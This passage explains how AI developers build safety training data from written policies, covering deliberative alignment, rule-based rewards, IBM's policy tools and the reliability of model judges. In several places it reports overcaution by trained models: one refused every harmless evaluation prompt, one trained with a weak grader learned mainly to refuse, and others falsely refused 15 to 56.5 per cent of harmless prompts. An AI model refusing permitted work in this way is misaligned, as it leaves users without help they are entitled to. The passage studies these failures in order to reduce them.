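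OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, uses the detailed safety policy directly in training. A reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant safety rules and writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the rules, scores the result. The first model then trains on the best examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them and reason from them. Reinforcement learning follows, and a model again scores the answers. People write the rules and decide which kinds of request each one covers, but they don't write example answers. OpenAI reported that the method reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals in its o-series reasoning models. The method makes the quality of the policy more important, because no annotator interprets ambiguous rules before the model is trained on them.

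### Scoring responses one rule at a time

Mu and colleagues ran the most useful comparison with human labels. They had found that instructions were hard to convey to annotators and that policy changes made old labels obsolete. They had also found that models answer a narrow question, such as whether a response contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Their method, rule-based rewards, therefore splits the policy into yes-or-no statements such as "refuses", "judgemental" and "complies". BeaverTails had improved its human annotation in much the same way.

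A grader, which is itself a language model, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. During reinforcement learning, these probabilities adjust the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x, y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x, y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response.
- $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from the helpfulness reward model.
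- $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability that statement $i$ is true.
- $w_i$ is the weight of that statement.

Suppose a user asks how to hack voting machines. The weights are +1.5 for refusing, −1 for being judgemental and −2 for complying, and the grader is certain about each statement:

| Response | Helpfulness score | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of an attack | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
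| Plain refusal | 1.0 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 1.1 | +0.5 | 1.6 |

(These numbers are invented.) The helpfulness score alone would reward the attack most, but the rules put the plain refusal first. A fitting procedure sets the weights so that, for each prompt, a better response scores at least 1 point higher than a worse one. Here the plain refusal scores only 0.9 higher than the scolding one, so the procedure would slightly increase the penalty for judgemental language. The fitting can be done on a laptop in a few minutes.

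For comparison, annotators who had worked on similar prompts for months rated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. Mu and colleagues then trained three models of about the same size as GPT-4, and researchers on the team judged their responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
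| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards had the highest F1 score, but the one trained on human labels was the safest. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged 1.2 per cent of responses as unsafe for the model trained on human labels, 4.8 per cent for the one trained with rule-based rewards and 14.3 per cent for the one trained without safety data. The model trained without safety data had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human labels, which suggests that F1 is a poor way to choose between these models when violations are serious.

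Better-designed human data might have performed better. After the first training run, the model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set because the data contained too few examples in which annotators had ranked such a refusal low. The researchers repaired the data and trained again, and the 84.7 per cent comes from that second run. The experiment therefore compares a set of rules with one imperfect human dataset, which makes it weaker evidence about human annotation in general.

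The method saved a lot of labelling. Researchers labelled 518 responses to tune the grader's instructions, and a model wrote the other examples. When Mu and colleagues cut the human preference data to the same number of responses, the resulting model was slightly worse than the rule-based one on both measures, although different people had labelled the two sets. The remaining human work was harder than rating responses. People had to agree on the policy, split it into statements, write instructions for the grader and check that it followed them.

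### Generating data from a written policy

A developer can also use the policy to produce the training data. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes tools for this that IBM released in August 2026. For each risk, the policy lists what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. In a sample policy for places where adults may drink, a reply to a request about minors and beer can't explain how to get round an age check, but it may state the legal drinking age. Another, for places that ban alcohol, prohibits even recipes that contain it.

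The tools turn an entry into prompts and responses in five steps:

1. A language model writes prompts that try to break the policy, guided by the entry and a few example prompts from people.
2. The pipeline removes near-duplicates.
3. Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier, discards prompts that the policy would treat as safe.
4. A language model writes a response, using the list of what a reply may contain.
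5. Granite Guardian discards unsafe responses.

Step 3 removes prompts that look malicious but are harmless. This is sensible for adversarial data, but a model needs these borderline prompts to avoid false refusals. A developer who trained on the output alone would have no borderline prompts, and in the LIS experiments, training without them led to false refusals on 56.5 per cent of harmless prompts. A person also has to notice when the generator fails. For some risks, the open models could not easily write malicious prompts, and an earlier version of the pipeline delivered safe prompts instead without warning. The researchers responded by supplying more examples.

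Baracaldo and colleagues observed people editing and writing the policies. Legal, cybersecurity and AI specialists began with 102 draft policies that overlapped and sometimes conflicted. Five of the specialists merged, corrected and discarded entries until 80 remained, and a sixth person, who had real authority in the organisation, approved or rejected each one. In a smaller trial, three lawyers wrote a new policy from scratch, copying the files into Word to edit them.

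IBM reports that it successfully trained models on the resulting data but gives no violation rates or false refusal rates. A developer also needs to check the licences of the models in such a pipeline, because many forbid using the models' output to train other models.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge that resembles the model in training may overlook the same mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which come from different companies, agreed with each other more (F1 of 0.62) than either did with the human majority (0.47 and 0.44). The experiment can't show whether the models misread the labels in the same way or applied them more consistently than the crowd workers did.

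However, Oesterling and colleagues found that AI annotators often disagreed about responses from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, a related safety dataset. Both datasets mark responses as safe or unsafe but come without detailed guidelines, which leaves room for different interpretations. Comparing judges from several developers will therefore reveal some of their errors, just as comparing several annotators does, but people still need to check a sample of the items on which all the judges agree.

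Mu and colleagues had a version of this problem, because they used the same statements to shape the training reward and to measure the automatic results. They acknowledged that this could hide errors and added the human evaluation above as a check, which ranked the three models in the same order as the automatic evaluation.

Consistent mistakes are the bigger danger in replacing annotators with models. If one annotator in twenty misreads the rule on paracetamol, about 5 per cent of the labels under it are wrong. If the instructions for a model judge misstate the rule, nearly all of the labels are wrong. Repeated runs will still agree, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate. In *BabelSafe*, models extracted safety rules from regulations five times, and 98.6 per cent of the rules reappeared from one run to the next. People still compared the rules with the regulations,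 which would catch a rule the models had misread every time.

Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of grader model for rule-based rewards. The grader judges whether statements about a response are true, and its average accuracy rose from 44 per cent for the smallest size to 94 per cent for the largest. The model trained with the smallest grader learned mainly to refuse. It was about as safe as the model trained with the largest grader, so a developer who measured only the violation rate would have missed the problem.

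Wrong instructions to a model are easier to fix than badly trained annotators, because once someone notices the error, a developer can correct the text and run every label again. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a model does the bulk labelling and trained reviewers validate samples. Error rates are monitored across types of content to reveal any consistent bias against one type. The system also spares people from reading most of the harmful material. However, it only measures how common violations are. For training data, the samples would have to be large enough to cover each rule.

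### How much still comes from vendors

Developers seldom publish what share of their safety data comes from vendors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lists data-labelling services, paid contractors and data Anthropic generated itself among the sources of training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) mentions human trainers. Neither gives proportions or separates safety data from the rest. Stanford's transparency report gave Meta a zero on disclosing where the new human-generated data for Llama 4 came from.

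Meta's account of Llama 3 is still the most specific. By 2024 the trend toward model-written data was well under way, and a model had written most of Meta's fine-tuning data. For safety, however, Meta used mainly human-generated data from vendors, and added machine-written adversarial prompts to improve coverage.

The only percentages for the share of human safety data come from one OpenAI experiment, where it made up about 3 per cent of the SFT data and 1 per cent of the preference data. Helpfulness data made up the rest. That small share of safety data was enough to make the model refuse about 15 per cent of harmless prompts, so a developer could reduce human annotation to a very small share of its data and still have to get that share right.
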